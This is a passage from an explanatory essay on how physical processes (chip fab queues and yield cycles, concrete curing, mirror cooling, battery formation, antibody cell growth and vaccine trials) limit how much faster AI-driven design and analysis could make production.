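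If lithography can handle 1,000 wafers a day and etching can handle 1,250, speeding up etching would still leave the factory's throughput at 1,000 wafers a day. An hour lost at lithography reduces output by about 42 wafers, which the factory can never recover.

Goldratt's claim that time saved away from the bottleneck is worthless holds for cycle time only under some conditions. Suppose an etching machine needs an hour per lot and is busy 80 percent of the time. By Kingman's formula, a lot spends five hours there on average, including the wait. If etching takes 20 percent less time, the machine is busy only 64 percent of the time and the average falls to about 2.2 hours. Each visit is nearly three hours shorter, even though etching was not the bottleneck. But this gain lasts only if managers keep starting wafers at the same rate. If they keep the number of wafers in process constant, the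 cycle time stays the same by Little's law, because throughput has not changed, and the wafers spend the saved hours in the queue for lithography.

It can also be hard to tell which machine in a chip factory is the bottleneck, because the bottleneck moves as machines fail and the mix of products changes. *TBM 427* argues that product development rarely has one obvious blockage, and that Goldratt himself later emphasized policy and coordination more.

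### What AI scheduling has gained so far

Most factories use fixed rules to choose the next lot whenever a machine becomes free. An exact schedule for the whole factory would take too long to compute. Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs*, note that even a schedule that took a few hours to calculate would be useless, because conditions on the factory floor change within minutes. Faster computation would therefore be directly useful for scheduling.

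Stöckermann and colleagues, several of them at the chipmaker Infineon, trained small neural networks to score the waiting lots. Because the effect of one choice may appear only weeks later, mixed with the effects of thousands of others, they judged each network by the result of a whole simulated run and used the best ones to generate the next set. On a public model with five machines, the method reduced lateness by more than 10 percent. On a model of a real factory with over 1,000 machines, it reduced lateness by up to 4 percent and raised throughput by up to 1 percent. The larger model was a harder problem, and the factory's existing rules were harder to improve on because specialists had already tuned them for each group of machines.

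In *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*, Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain. They tested their AI systems in a simulator with real industrial data, on ten situations not used in training. The best system raised throughput by 20.7 percent compared with processing lots in order of arrival. Simply choosing the lot with the shortest next step raised it by 13.9 percent, so the AI system's throughput was only about 6 percent higher than that of this simple rule, and the margins of error overlap.

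The simple rule also did badly on a large public model that Stöckermann and colleagues tested, where it finished 21 percent fewer wafers than processing lots in order of arrival. A large improvement over a simple rule may therefore mainly show that the rule did not suit the factory. For factories that specialists have already tuned, the gain of up to 1 percent is probably a better guide to what current methods add. That gain would still be worth a lot of money, since these factories cost millions of dollars a week to run. Both groups tested their systems in simulation, and Yeganeh and colleagues had only about a month of production data.

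Better scheduling can also prevent some repeated work. Some steps must follow one another within a time limit, and wafers that wait too long may corrode or have to repeat the previous step. INFICON's *Why and How Fabs Should Focus on CT Improvement* reports that most people its author talks to think shorter cycle times mean fewer scrapped wafers, though this is practitioners' opinion, not a measurement.

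### Building the factory differently

Engineers have also reduced waiting by changing the machines and steps that schedulers take as given. Some machines now deposit a film and etch it in the same enclosure, so wafers don't queue between the two steps. Older lithography machines had to split some fine patterns over two or three exposures, each with its own etching and cleaning. Machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light can print some of these patterns in one exposure. A director at ASML, which makes the EUV machines, told Semiconductor Engineering in 2017 that this could take at least a month off the production cycle for 7-nanometre chips.

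Rapidus is trying a bigger change by processing wafers singly at every step, even where other factories treat a whole batch at once. It claims that this cuts the cycle for 2-nanometre chips from the typical 120 days to 50. Its figure for urgent lots is 15 days, which is less than the 24 to 40 days of working time estimated for an ordinary 120-day cycle. If both figures are right, Rapidus must have shortened the working time as well as the queues, which is plausible because a wafer no longer has to wait for the rest of its batch.

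The company has yet to show this in mass production, which it plans for 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* warns that processing wafers one at a time lowers the throughput of some machines, requires more expensive equipment and could even lengthen production cycles. The clearest early result, reported by Converge Digest, is that Rapidus had working test transistors 12 days after its first lot entered the factory in 2025. But a test transistor doesn't need most of a finished chip's wiring layers, so those 12 days are not a full production cycle.

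### Raising yield takes several cycles

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. It is often low in a new process, and engineers raise it by running wafers, finding the faults, changing the settings and running more wafers. Futurum Group's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* says this took three to six months for older generations of chips and now takes about a year for advanced ones.

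Suppose a new process needs three rounds, each depending on the result of the previous one, and engineers take 20 days to analyse each round. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the length of the cycle affects the value of faster thinking.

| Days for one cycle | Three rounds, 20 days' analysis each | Three rounds, instant analysis | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 420 | 360 | 1.17 |
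| 50 | 210 | 150 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 105 | 45 | 2.33 |

With a 120-day cycle, instant analysis saves 60 days. A better diagnosis that eliminates one of the three rounds saves 140 days, even if analysis is no faster. Better diagnosis therefore matters more here than faster analysis, though speed becomes more valuable as cycles get shorter. Test wafers can travel as hot lots, so the lower rows of the table are more realistic for them than for ordinary production.

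Engineers don't have to wait for the end of a cycle to find every fault, because inspection along the way reveals some within days. They can also try different settings on different wafers in one round, but a lot of 25 test wafers costs $500,000 to $750,000, based on Futurum Group's figure of $20,000 to $30,000 per advanced wafer. Rapidus expects a further gain from processing wafers one at a time, because it can adjust the settings for one wafer, inspect it and apply what worked to the next. It also plans to train AI models on the measurements from each wafer, according to Design & Reuse. The company aims to bring the year back down to three to six months. It had not published a yield figure when Tom's Hardware published *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* in 2026.

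Simulation could replace some rounds, but probably not all. A small change in one step can cause a fault hundreds of steps later, some faults appear only in large-scale production, and a model cannot learn from a fault that no sensor has recorded.

A design error found in finished chips also adds a full production cycle. For 7-nanometre chips, new masks take about 9.5 days, factory processing takes 80 to 85 days, and packaging and testing take up to six weeks. Even if an AI system corrected the design instantly, the new chips would arrive about 19 weeks later. Finding the error before making the masks would avoid this delay.

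### How much AGI could add to chip production

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do any cognitive work a person can. Some people in the industry argue that AGI would do little for chip production in its first few years. Advanced factories already employ few people besides maintenance crews, so there is little labour to replace. New factories take years to build, and raising yield requires processing real wafers. The most advanced chips also need EUV machines, which only ASML makes. It builds a few dozen a year from specialised parts that few suppliers can produce. Customers order the machines a year or more ahead, and an AGI would still have to wait for them, however well it planned production.

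The argument is strong for the number of wafers that factories can start. The gain of up to 1 percent in the Infineon study also fits the argument, although a small neural network produced that gain, not anything close to AGI.

Chip output depends on yield, the share of chips that work, as well as on the number of wafers. If better diagnosis raised the yield of a new process from 50 to 80 percent, the factory would make 60 percent more working chips from the same number of wafers, with no new machines. The gain would be much smaller in a mature process, where most chips already work. Better engineering can also make each lithography machine faster, as it did in the increase from 100 to 275 wafers an hour.

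Chips can also improve without factories making more of them. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider these improvements separately from chip production. They estimate that today's type of chip could become about 200 times more energy-efficient, and that approaching a basic physical limit on the energy needed to erase information could bring the total gain to about a million times. This only partly answers the claim that factories limit AI progress. The estimates are for computation per unit of energy, so they do not directly give computation per wafer. They also cover how far chips could improve, not how soon. A new design needs new masks and at least one full cycle, and a new kind of transistor would need several rounds to raise its yield.

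In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI software has the most room for improvement, about a ten-trillion-fold gain. New software can run on existing chips, so none of that gain has to wait for new wafers to be made.

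## Concrete, cast glass and battery cells: steps timed by heat and chemistry

Buying more machines could shorten most of a wafer's wait in a chip factory, but it would not make concrete harden sooner, because hardening is a chemical reaction. Steps like this often take longer than their minimum process time because of a test, a safety margin or the shape of the part, which engineers can change more easily than the chemistry.

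### How thickness and temperature set the time

Heat leaves a solid object by diffusion, spreading from the hot middle to the cooler surface. The time this takes is roughly:

time ≈ thickness² ÷ diffusivity

Diffusivity measures how readily heat spreads through the material. A slab twice as thick holds twice as much heat, and the heat has twice as far to go, which halves the rate at which it flows out. The thicker slab therefore takes four times as long to cool, and a slab a tenth as thick cools in a hundredth of the time. For glass, with a diffusivity of about 0.6 square millimetres per second, the formula gives three minutes for a thickness of 1 centimetre, nearly five hours for 10 centimetres and 19 days for a metre. Dissolved substances diffuse through a material by the same rule, though usually much more slowly than heat.

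Chemical reactions run faster at higher temperatures. The Arrhenius relation gives the size of the effect:

rate = A × e^(−E/RT)

Here T is the absolute temperature, R is the gas constant, A is a constant for the reaction, and E is the activation energy, the energy molecules need to react. At a common activation energy of 50 kilojoules per mole, warming from 20 to 30 °C doubles the rate, and warming from 20 to 60 °C makes the reaction about 12 times faster.

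Heating speeds up unwanted reactions too. If a side reaction has twice the activation energy of the main one, it runs about 140 times as fast at 60 °C as at 20 °C. The product is then ready in a twelfth of the time but contains about 12 times as much of the unwanted substance. Rapid heating or cooling can also crack a part, because its hotter regions expand more than its cooler ones.

### Concrete and the 28-day test

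Concrete hardens because cement reacts with water. It gains strength quickly at first, then more and more slowly. The Constructor's *Why do we test concrete compressive strength after 28 days?* gives a rule of thumb of 16 percent of full strength after one day, 65 percent after seven, 90 percent after 14 and 99 percent after 28, though mixes differ. Builders don't need full strength for every purpose. Practical Engineering (2025), a construction series, explains that concrete is strong enough to walk on after a day, when builders can sometimes remove the formwork that held it in shape.

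Concrete's familiar 28-day wait comes from a strength test. The American Concrete Institute's building code bases the specified strength on samples crushed at 28 days unless the construction documents name another age, according to ACI's *Standards for 7-day and 28-day strength test results*. Engineers test the very strong concrete in the lower columns of tall buildings at 56 or 90 days instead, which the International Code Council explains as a way to save on materials.

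An earlier test would often be enough. The National Precast Concrete Association reports that a test at three or seven days closely predicts the 28-day strength, but the authorities still want the 28-day result on record. Slater (1926) wrote in *Relation of 7-Day to 28-Day Compressive Strength of Mortar and Concrete* that many people saw little relation between the 7-day and 28-day strengths, and that this belief hindered the use of the earlier test.

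Dropping the 28-day test would save little time on most sites, because builders usually carry on while the samples harden. This overlap means they may have put new floors on weak concrete if the test fails, but the seven-day test gives them an early warning.

Warmth speeds up the chemical reactions that harden concrete. Engineers can estimate the concrete's strength from a record of its temperature, using what Giatec, a maker of concrete sensors, calls the maturity method. The simplest version multiplies time by the number of degrees above a base temperature, often 0 °C. With that base, seven days at 20 °C count the same as three and a half days at 40 °C. Some factories steam-cure concrete parts so that they can reuse each mould after a day.

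Steam curing takes fuel, and concrete that hardens hot is often weaker in the end than concrete that hardens slowly. Concrete cured above about 70 °C may also crack months or years later as new compounds form inside it. Builders can instead use more cement, finer cement or chemical accelerators to make concrete gain strength early without steam. These mixes cost more, and they give off their heat sooner, which makes cracks more likely in a thick wall, where heat cannot easily escape. In the eight-step project, faster curing would have saved no time while the pressure vessel was on order.

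### A telescope mirror and a silicon crystal

The Giant Magellan Telescope, under construction in Chile, will have seven mirrors, each 8.4 metres across. To cast one, a laboratory at the University of Arizona loads nearly 20 tons of glass onto a mould in a rotating furnace. SciTechDaily reports that the furnace heats the glass to 1,165 °C for about five hours, until it melts into the mould. McDonald Observatory's *The Giant Magellan Telescope’s Final Mirror Fabrication Begins* gives the cooling time as three months, which is more than 400 times as long as the heating.

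Slow cooling prevents stress. If the surface of the glass stiffens and shrinks well before the middle does, the two pull against each other permanently, and the mirror may warp or crack. When a slab cools steadily from both faces, the middle stays hotter than the surface:

temperature difference = cooling rate × thickness² ÷ (8 × diffusivity)

Glass that cools from 1,165 °C to room temperature in three months loses about 13 degrees a day on average. At that rate, the middle of a solid slab half a metre thick would be nearly 8 degrees hotter than its surface. In a wall 3 centimetres thick, the difference would be only 0.03 degrees.

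The Arizona mirrors are honeycombs of thin glass walls, which makes them light. They cool much more slowly than this formula alone would require, because the mould fills the spaces between the walls and holds back the heat, and because the laboratory has to keep the whole disc at nearly the same temperature. Some of the three months may also be caution, since a crack would waste both the glass and the work of building the mould, which took technicians four months for the sixth mirror (Tech Briefs, 2023).

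Cooling is a small part of the schedule. The University of Arizona's *The last required piece of the world's largest telescope takes shape* gives four years for the surface work after cooling. *Giant Magellan Telescope project casts 7th and final mirror (photos)* gives four months for cooling and four years for the whole process. By these figures, a mirror that needed no cooling would be finished only 5 to 8 percent sooner. The spinning furnace probably saves more time, because it pushes the molten glass into a curve close to the final one and leaves less to grind. Other designs avoid large castings. Each of the two Keck telescopes in Hawaii combines 36 smaller, thinner mirrors, but a control system has to constantly keep them aligned.

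Manufacturers of silicon wafers have to pull a single crystal slowly out of molten silicon. To avoid defects, they control the ratio of the pulling speed to the temperature gradient where the crystal meets the melt, a rule described in *Interpretation of the Formation Volume of Defects in Crystal Growth* (2019). If they pull too fast for the gradient, the crystal has too many sites where atoms are missing. A steeper gradient allows faster pulling but puts more stress on the crystal, and researchers have not settled whether stress changes the best ratio. Manufacturers could instead draw thin ribbons of silicon horizontally from the surface of the melt. *Weak Stefan Formulation for Bulk Crystal Growth with Non-smooth Interfaces* (2021) attributes this method's failure to reach industrial speeds to a limit on pulling speed that appeared in experiments and that theory could not conclusively explain.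 The paper offers an explanation based on a new mathematical model. Faster thinking could help with this kind of obstacle, though engineers would still have to try any solution in a furnace.

### The first charge of a battery cell

A newly assembled lithium-ion cell needs more processing before it is ready to use. First, the liquid electrolyte soaks into the electrodes. The manufacturer then charges the cell slowly for the first time, a step called formation. Some of the lithium reacts with the electrolyte and forms a thin layer on the negative electrode, which protects it from most further reactions. Finally, the cell rests on a shelf for a period called ageing.

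Wood, Li and An, in *Formation Challenges of Lithium-Ion Battery Manufacturing*, estimate that soaking and formation take three to seven days and ageing takes up to two more weeks. Together these steps can take up a quarter of a factory's floor space. Witt, Bläubaum and colleagues, in *Origin of Performance Improvements in Lithium-Ion Cells after Fast Formation*, estimate that formation and ageing account for about 30 percent of production costs, not counting materials.

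Manufacturers charge cells slowly partly because they expect this to produce a better protective layer and partly to avoid lithium plating. If the current is too high, lithium ions reach the negative electrode faster than they can enter it, and some turn into metal on its surface. This wastes lithium, and the metal can grow into needles that short-circuit the cell.

Recent experiments suggest that the usual first charge is slower than many cells need. *Researchers discover a surprising way to jump-start battery performance* (Chui, 2024) describes an experiment in which Stanford University and SLAC, a US national laboratory, cut the first charge from 10 hours to 20 minutes. The fast-charged cells lasted 50 percent longer on average. They also lost about 30 percent of their lithium at the start, compared with 9 percent under previous methods. The researchers think this loss explains the longer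 life, because it leaves spare room in the positive electrode, which then works more efficiently. But lost lithium can no longer store charge, so the fast-charged cells probably start with less capacity.

Such results may not apply to every cell, because thickness matters here too. In *Enabling fast formation for lithium-ion batteries with a localized high-concentration electrolyte*, Ober and Manthiram (2025) completed the first charge and discharge in about three hours without harm, using electrodes as thin as those common in research. At the same charging rate, cells with more than twice as much electrode material per unit of area, closer to those in industry, lost much of their capacity within about ten cycles. An electrolyte with a different lithium salt largely solved the problem and kept the time at about three hours, with some loss of capacity. The new salt costs more, and electrolytes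 of this type generally conduct ions less well.

Heating cells during formation has mixed effects. Witt and colleagues charged cells at 20 °C five times as fast as usual, which cut formation time by over 80 percent. These cells delivered up to 41 percent more charge in a fast discharge. Cells formed at 35 or 50 °C often discharged well too, but they accepted no more charge in a fast recharge than slowly formed cells, and sometimes less. Klick, Finster and colleagues (2026) found that cells formed at 80 °C lost more capacity at the start than cells formed at 45 or 60 °C, but then lost it more slowly.

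Faster charging during formation shortens the whole sequence only a little if the cells then age on a shelf for two weeks. Ageing lets the protective layer settle and also reveals faulty cells, which gradually lose their charge. Witt and colleagues mention a patented alternative that measures the leakage current over hours instead of tracking the fall in voltage over weeks. Suppose formation takes three days and ageing two weeks, for a total of 17 days. Cutting formation to three hours would reduce the total to about 14 days. If a leakage test also cut ageing to one day, the total would be just over one day.

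| | Two weeks' ageing | One day's ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Three-day formation | 17 | 4 |
| Three-hour formation | 14.1 | 1.1 |

Faster formation makes the sequence 1.2 times as fast with the old ageing time and about 3.6 times as fast with the new one. The figures in the right-hand column hold only if the protective layer doesn't need two weeks to settle. Witt and colleagues knew of no dedicated study of how ageing affects a cell's later performance, so they could not tell how much of the ageing time a manufacturer could safely cut.

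A manufacturer may want faster formation even if ageing takes as long as before. By Little's law, a factory that cuts formation from three days to three hours and keeps the same output has one twenty-fourth as many cells on its chargers at any moment. It would need far fewer chargers and less floor space, though a customer would receive a new cell only about three days sooner.

### Testing a faster method

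Engineers can make a step faster than its current method allows by changing the method, but they then have to find out whether the new product is good enough, which can take much longer than the step itself.

Lechner, Kollenda and colleagues (2024), in *Cost modeling for the GWh-scale production of modern lithium-ion battery cells*, estimate that an electric car with a range of 200 kilometres needs a battery that lasts about 1,000 charging cycles. If a laboratory takes an hour to charge a cell and an hour to discharge it, 1,000 cycles take 83 days. The laboratory can test many methods at once, and the SLAC and Stanford experiment described in *Data-driven analysis of battery formation reveals the role of electrode utilization* (2024) tested 62 on 186 cells. But if each round of tests depends on the last, every round adds nearly 12 weeks. As with chip yields, better analysis can make whole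 rounds of tests unnecessary. The SLAC and Stanford researchers used machine learning to identify current and temperature as the most important of dozens of factors.

Shorter tests can miss differences in how long cells last. *Data-driven approaches for the fast formation of lithium-ion pouch cells* (2024) describes two methods that cut formation from 53.3 hours to 5.3 and 2.4 hours. Tests at the end of production, which included 72 hours of ageing, showed no significant loss of quality. But in a longer test later, the 5.3-hour cells lasted 11.5 percent fewer cycles than ordinary cells, while the 2.4-hour cells lasted 6.6 percent more.

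The researchers could also predict a cell's life from its first 50 cycles, which would take about four days at two hours per cycle. The average error was 7.4 percent, about as large as the differences between the methods. Averaging over many cells might reduce the error, but a model trained on existing methods may fail for a new one that makes cells wear out differently. *Systematic Feature Design for Cycle Life Prediction of Lithium-Ion Batteries During Formation* (2024) describes an attempt to predict a cell's life even earlier, from measurements taken during formation. Some of these measurements need an extra slow cycle of about a day.

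Laboratories can also test cells at higher temperatures to make them age faster. But heat speeds up some kinds of damage more than others, so the method that does best in a hot test may not do best in a car.

New concrete mixes also need testing, because the maturity method works only after engineers have measured how each mix gains strength. A builder who changes the mix to save a few days may first have to spend weeks crushing samples to get those measurements.

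A manufacturer can keep using the old method while it tests the new one, so the tests don't interrupt production. If a project needs the new method from the start, the tests may be on the critical path. Some uncertainty remains after the tests, because a car battery also ages over ten years or more while the car is parked, and 12 weeks of constant cycling cannot reproduce that.

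## An antibody made by living cells: how growth sets the schedule

Most antibody drugs are made by living cells, which must first multiply until there are enough of them to fill a production vessel. An antibody is a protein that sticks to one particular target, such as a virus or a molecule on a tumour. Tan, Ji and colleagues, who work for the manufacturer WuXi Biologics, report in *Further accelerating biologics development from DNA to IND* (2024) that the work between having an antibody's gene and applying for a first trial in people typically takes 12 to 15 months. Several companies cut this to about three months during the COVID-19 pandemic, they report, though the cells did not divide any faster.

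### From a gene to a bank of frozen cells

Most manufacturers use Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cells, which grow well in large tanks. Engineers add the antibody's gene, which usually lands at random places in each cell's DNA, so some cells make far more antibody than others. They then grow the cells in conditions where only those with the new gene survive. The survivors form a mixed population called a stable pool. Producing this pool takes four to six weeks, according to Curia's *Leveraging Monoclonal Antibodies* (2026).

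Next, the engineers look for one productive cell whose descendants will make all the drug. Regulators normally require a single ancestor, because a mixed population can drift over time and change the product. *Loss of a newly discovered microRNA in Chinese hamster ovary cells* describes one search in which researchers put about 6,000 single cells into separate wells and let them grow for 14 days before picking the most productive. At its fastest, WuXi chooses the final cell line ten weeks after adding the gene.

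A cell line also has to keep making the antibody after many divisions. To check this, engineers usually grow the cells for at least 60 doublings, which can take about three months, and compare them with the original stock. WuXi now starts the check earlier and stops at 30 doublings. AstraZeneca skipped it for its COVID-19 antibodies, accepting that a less stable line might make the drug more expensive to produce.

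The company then freezes vials of the chosen cells as a master cell bank. Later batches descend from this bank, so the cell-line work happens once per drug.

### Counting the doublings

A vial holds about a millilitre of cells, and a large production vessel holds 15,000 litres. The time to get from one to the other is:

time = doubling time × log₂(final cells ÷ starting cells)

The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of final to starting cells. Suppose the vial contains 10 million cells and the full vessel needs 10 million per millilitre, or 150 trillion in total. That is 15 million times as many, which takes about 24 doublings, or about 24 days at one doubling a day.

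Cells grow poorly when they are spread too thinly, so workers move them through a series of larger and larger vessels, called a seed train. Sigma-Aldrich's *Seed Train Intensification Using High Cell Density Cryopreservation* gives the length of a traditional seed train as 20 to 30 days. The last few doublings happen in the production vessel. If workers fill it at a density of 1.2 million cells per millilitre, 21 of the 24 doublings happen in the seed train.

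One doubling a day is approximate. *Development of a CHO cell line for stable production of recombinant antibodies* reports a doubling time of 12 to 14 hours, which would halve the schedule. But the researchers split the cells one to four every two or three days. If the cells only quadrupled between splits, they doubled every 24 to 36 hours on average.

The size of the batch has little effect on the schedule because the number of doublings grows with the logarithm of batch size. A vessel ten times larger adds just over three days. If the antibody were twice as potent, each patient would need half as much, and the smaller batch would be ready one day sooner. The doubling time matters more, since a cell line that doubles every 30 hours instead of every 24 adds six days.

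### The production culture and purification

In the production vessel, the cells multiply for a few days and then mostly make antibody, while workers add nutrients. Brian Kelley (2009), in *Industrialization of mAb production technology*, writes that this culture takes 7 to 14 days. *Design of experiments‐guided membrane capture facilitates integration of continuous virus inactivation* describes a more recent 2,000-litre culture that ran for 14 days, still within that range, and reached 5.5 grams of antibody per litre.

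Purification is quicker. Centrifuges and filters remove the cells, and a column of antibody-binding material captures the product. Acid inactivates viruses, two more columns remove other impurities, a very fine filter catches any remaining viruses, and a last filtration concentrates the antibody. Kelley puts each step at under two days, and often one day, so the whole sequence takes roughly one to two weeks.

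Several production vessels can therefore share one purification line. Kelley's model plant has six 15,000-litre vessels, each running 20 to 24 batches a year, so it harvests a batch every two and a half to three days. Each batch still spends five or six weeks in culture. For a drug already in production, instant thinking would save almost none of that time.

### Tests that wait for something to grow

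Before a new cell bank enters the factory, the company tests it for bacteria, mycoplasma (very small bacteria without cell walls) and viruses, because a contaminated bank could close the plant for a long clean-up.

The standard sterility test keeps samples in nutrient broth for 14 days and looks for cloudiness. The doubling formula explains why it takes so long. Suppose a single microbe has to become a billion before the broth looks cloudy, which takes 30 doublings. A bacterium that doubles every 20 minutes reaches a billion in ten hours, but one that doubles every ten hours needs more than 12 days. An instrument that could detect a million microbes would save ten doublings and find the slow one in about eight days. Rapid sterility tests save time by detecting chemical signs of growth before the broth turns cloudy, and commonly take about a week.

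The virus test is slower. Technicians add a sample to healthy cells and watch them for 28 days. Preparation and reporting bring the total to seven to eight weeks. WuXi instead sequences all the genetic material in the sample and compares it with known viruses, which takes about two weeks because nothing has to grow. Sequencing can't tell a live virus from harmless fragments of one, and the company uses it to release the bank conditionally.

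Manufacturers can also overlap the tests with production. Staff at Vir Biotechnology started a production run before sterility and mycoplasma results were available. They judged the risk very low because of their laboratory procedures, and they used disposable vessels for the early production stages (Kelley, 2021, *Delivering therapeutic mAbs for COVID-19*). As long as the tests finish before any patient receives the drug, the main danger is to the factory.

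Two more sets of tests come later. One checks the harvested culture, and the other shows that purification removes viruses. Each typically takes four months, but WuXi says it has cut each to less than two.

### Is the growth time irreducible?

The 24 days are the minimum process time only for one organism, one starting stock and one method, even though nobody can make a cell divide on command. The same is true of the three fixed months in the 36-month biomedical project.

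The easiest change is to start with more cells. A frozen stock a thousand times larger saves ten doublings.

| Starting stock | Doublings needed for 150 trillion cells |
|---|---|
| One selected cell | 47 |
| Vial of 10 million cells | 24 |
| Bag of 10 billion cells | 14 |

Measured savings fit this arithmetic. Cytiva's *Intensifying your fed-batch process using cryobags* (2025) reports that bags of densely packed frozen cells can seed a vessel 500 times more densely and save up to nine days. A 500-fold increase takes about nine doublings. Müller, Ott and colleagues (2023), in *Seed Train Intensification Using an Ultra-High Cell Density Cell Banking Process*, froze cells at 260 million per millilitre and cut the seed train by more than 35 percent. Ott, Ott and colleagues (2024), in *Process Intensification by Inoculating Antibody Production Bioreactors Directly from Cryovials*, went further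 and seeded production vessels directly from frozen vials.

Cell density has nearly reached its limit. At 200 million per millilitre, cells already fill more than a tenth of the liquid, and *Perfusion development and its potential for cell therapy manufacturing with adherent cells* reports little room for improvement. Even a solid mass of cells would save only about three more doublings, though a company can always save more by freezing a larger bag of cells.

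The company first has to grow the cells in that bag. For an established drug, it does this before the order arrives, just as the workshop kept motors in stock. This saves much less time on the first batch of a new drug, because its cells all descend from one recently selected cell and need about 47 doublings, however the company divides them between the bank and the seed train.

Engineers can also start the production vessel with more cells. Lemire, Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *N‐1 semi‐continuous transient perfusion in shake flask for ultra‐high density seeding*, note that starting with more than 10 million cells per millilitre can shorten the culture, raise the final concentration of the product, or both. *Bioengineering Outlook on Cultivated Meat Production* reports that the production culture can be 13 to 43 percent shorter. In *Pre-stage perfusion and ultra-high seeding cell density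 in CHO fed-batch culture*, dense seeding instead raised output, giving 1.9 times as much antibody in a run of the same length. In both cases the extra cells have to grow in the preceding vessel, so some of the time moves to an earlier step. A shorter production culture frees the production vessel sooner, which helps a busy plant more than someone waiting for a first batch.

### Faster organisms, and no organism at all

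Using bacteria would shorten the growth far more than using a larger cell bank would. The doubling times below, except the one for CHO cells, come from *Levers for Biological Progress* (McCarty, 2024).

| Organism | Doubling time | Time for 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| CHO or human cells | about 1 day | 24 days |
| *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium | 20 minutes | 8 hours |
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium | 9.4 minutes | under 4 hours |

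McCarty, an editor at the publisher Asimov Press, doubts that 20 minutes is a physical limit even for *E. coli*. A smaller genome would take less time to copy, and researchers could select the fastest-growing mutants.

Bacteria make insulin well, but they cannot make every product. A full antibody is larger than insulin and carries sugar chains that ordinary bacteria do not add. These chains affect how the immune system responds to the antibody. Fungi are a possible compromise. *Transcriptomics analysis identifies folding and secretion related genes* describes a fungus that made several known antibodies, including the cancer drug Keytruda, in six-day cultures. However, a fungus's sugars differ from a person's, and those strains had not been modified to change the sugars they attach. Regulators also have decades of safety experience with CHO cells, which they would not have with a new organism.

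In cell-free synthesis, technicians break cells open and use the extract to make proteins encoded by added DNA. The reaction takes hours and can make some proteins that would kill a living cell. The extract comes from cultured cells, but one frozen stock can be used for many different proteins, so technicians can grow the cells before anyone has designed the product. Large batches are expensive, and standard bacterial extracts don't add an antibody's sugar chains. The method is therefore most useful for quickly testing many candidates.

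Whole plants and animals are much slower, which is one reason manufacturers moved away from them. The first antibody drug, approved in 1986, came from cells that its makers grew as tumours inside mice (Kelley, 2024, *The history and potential future of monoclonal antibody therapeutics development and manufacturing*). A plant that yields 50 good seeds every four months would need five generations, or 20 months, to achieve the 15-million-fold increase that CHO cells manage in 24 days. Cattle would need about half a century, even if every cow had her first calf at two, had another every year and never died. Breeding also has to go one generation at a time, so a researcher who needs three successive crosses of mice waits about seven months, however many mice the laboratory keeps.

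### Where the saved months came from

Companies saved the most time during the pandemic by making the first trial doses from the mixed pool while they looked for a suitable single-cell line. At the manufacturer Catalent, the pool was ready in less than 25 days, while banking and checking single-cell lines took another 12 weeks. Lilly started a first trial less than two months after adding the gene, compared with 17 months on its traditional schedule.

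Regulators allowed this because of the emergency. For other diseases they still expected a cell line grown from a single cell. WuXi, which sells this service, counted 31 accelerated programmes up to June 2023, and they took six to ten months. Tan and colleagues chose only programmes planned to take ten months or less, so these figures show what a fast programme can achieve but are a poor guide to the average.

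Experience also saved time. Antibodies resemble one another, so a company that has purified many of them can start from a standard process and check that it works, instead of optimising each step in turn. Regeneron had only several days to test purification settings for its COVID-19 antibodies between the first research batch and the batch for safety studies. Bristol Myers Squibb saved two to three months of later development partly by using its standard nutrients and process.

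### Physical limits and better predictions

McCarty argues that many of the bottlenecks slowing biology are "biophysical, rather than computational". Putting a piece of DNA into cells can take up to a week, and nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it. He quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory spent six months on a failing project before discovering that a chemical from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. Amodei concedes, in the essay McCarty is replying to, that he sees no obvious way to speed up many of the waits for cells to grow.

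McCarty accepts that a good model can save time without making cells grow faster, because it reduces how often anyone has to grow them, just as a better diagnosis can spare a chip factory a round of test wafers. He lists more accurate models among the ways to test fewer proteins. He also describes models from the non-profit group Cultivarium that use a microbe's genome to predict how to grow it, even if nobody has grown it before. They predicted oxygen tolerance correctly 92 percent of the time and the best temperature 73 percent of the time, so a laboratory that relied on the temperature prediction would still have to try again in about a quarter of cases.

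The standard processes at Regeneron and Bristol Myers Squibb are better evidence for the reply, because knowledge replaced rounds of experiments in real drug programmes. But that knowledge came from years of making similar antibodies, and Tan and colleagues expect more complex molecules to need more development. McCarty sees the same difficulty for AI, since better models of cells need better data, which come from the slow experiments the models are supposed to replace. Predictions are therefore likely to save the most time on products similar to those already made, and the least on the first of a new kind.

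## COVID-19 vaccines and an AI-designed drug: how much of development is design

A company that can make a new medicine still has to test it in people. Phase I trials check safety and dose, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II trials look for signs that the medicine works, and Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. Published dates show that design took little of the total development time for two recent products, Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine and a lung drug that Insilico Medicine designed with AI.

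### Two days out of 342

Moderna's vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries the instructions for making a protein. Cells that take it up make the spike protein on the surface of the virus, and the immune system learns to recognise that protein. Scientists could write the instructions from the virus's genetic sequence, without a sample of the virus.

Moderna (2020) published the dates up to the first injection. The later dates come from *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* and *Shooting at a Moving Target*.

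| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese authorities share the virus's sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settle the design | 2 |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes the first batch for trials | 27 |
| 24 February | Moderna ships the batch after testing it | 44 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose in Phase I | 65 |
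| May | Phase II starts | 111 to 141 |
| Late July | Phase III starts | about 200 |
| 18 December | The United States authorises emergency use | 342 |

If the design had taken no time, the vaccine would have arrived after 340 days instead of 342, or 0.6 percent sooner.

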